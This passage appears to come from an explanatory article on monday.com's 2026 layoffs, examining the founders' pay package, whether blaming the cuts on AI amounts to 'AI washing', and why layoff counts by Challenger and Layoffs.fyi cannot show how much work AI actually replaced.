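| Maximum bonus | 200% of annual salary |

The company did not change the bonus rules. At three shekels to the dollar, the 2029 salary is about $480,000 a year and the largest possible bonus is about $960,000, for a total of about $1.4 million in cash. Around 90% of a $14 million package would therefore have to come from shares.

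monday.com defended the salaries by comparing them with those at similar companies. Even after the increase, it said, they would be about 85% of the 25th percentile, the level that a quarter of the comparison group falls below. This is a fair argument about salaries, but a salary of $480,000 is only about 3% of $14 million. The comparison leaves out nearly everything that people were arguing about.

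The timing made the request look worse. An extra $7 million for each founder comes to $14 million a year, as much as monday.com saves by cutting 87 jobs. However, the company pays salaries in cash, while share awards mostly dilute other shareholders. That difference may not have comforted employees who had just lost colleagues and perhaps some of the value of their own shares.

The pay rise is weak evidence of why the jobs were cut. It gives Mann and Zinman a stronger reason to raise the share price, and higher profits could help them do that. But faster growth would also raise the price, and the founders presumably had plenty of reason to care about it before the vote. The new package also rewards a higher share price in later years, so they would gain little from a cut that improved profits for a few quarters and then damaged the business.

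### AI washing

The Next Web attributed the term "AI washing" to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It means blaming AI for a decision that has other causes. Altman has an interest in this explanation because OpenAI sells AI, and AI companies are less to blame for lost jobs if employers are using AI as an excuse.

A company might prefer to say it is reorganising for AI because this suggests that management has a plan. Saying that it hired too many people would mean admitting a mistake, and saying that its growth has slowed may frighten investors.

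monday.com is an unusual case because it denied the most common form of the claim. It did not say that AI could do the work of the people it dismissed. It said that selling an AI product required a different organisation. To show that this was AI washing, a critic would have to show that the AI strategy was a pretext, and the evidence is against that. The company had relaunched its main product around AI agents more than two months before the layoffs.

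It is easier to defend the milder criticism that Mann and Zinman, in explaining the cuts, said much about AI and very little about slower growth or the previous year's expansion. The layoffs undid about a year of hiring, during which monday.com had told investors to expect strong growth through 2027. The letter's account of AI may be sincere and still leave out facts that reflect less well on management.

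### What layoff counts can and cannot show

Two organisations supply many of the figures in news reports about AI and layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Layoffs.fyi is a website that tracks job cuts at technology companies. Neither can check whether a company's explanation for its layoffs is true.

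Сизов reported in July that Layoffs.fyi had counted more than 122,000 technology jobs cut in 2026. He also wrote that a record 78% of companies had cited the need to refocus on AI as a reason for their layoffs that year.

The 78% is easy to misread. A company that dismisses people to spend more on AI may be refocusing, even if no AI system does their work. The figure is also a share of companies, not of jobs. If four companies each cut 50 jobs and mention AI, while a fifth cuts 800 and does not, then 80% of the companies mention AI but account for only 20% of the jobs cut.

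monday.com shows a further problem. A count based on stated reasons could list its 620 job cuts under AI, because the company linked them to its AI strategy, although management denied that AI had replaced anyone. The roughly 470 people it decided not to hire would not appear at all, because nobody lost a job. Yet Glazer linked that decision to AI productivity much more directly. The count would include the jobs for which the evidence of replacement is weaker and miss those for which it is stronger.

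To measure how much of the dismissed employees' work AI took over at monday.com, researchers would need to check, say, a year later whether an AI agent, a remaining employee, an outside partner or nobody was doing their tasks. They would also need to compare the results with similar teams that had adopted the same AI tools without layoffs. Otherwise they could conclude that AI had taken over work when the remaining staff were working longer hours or small customers were getting worse service.
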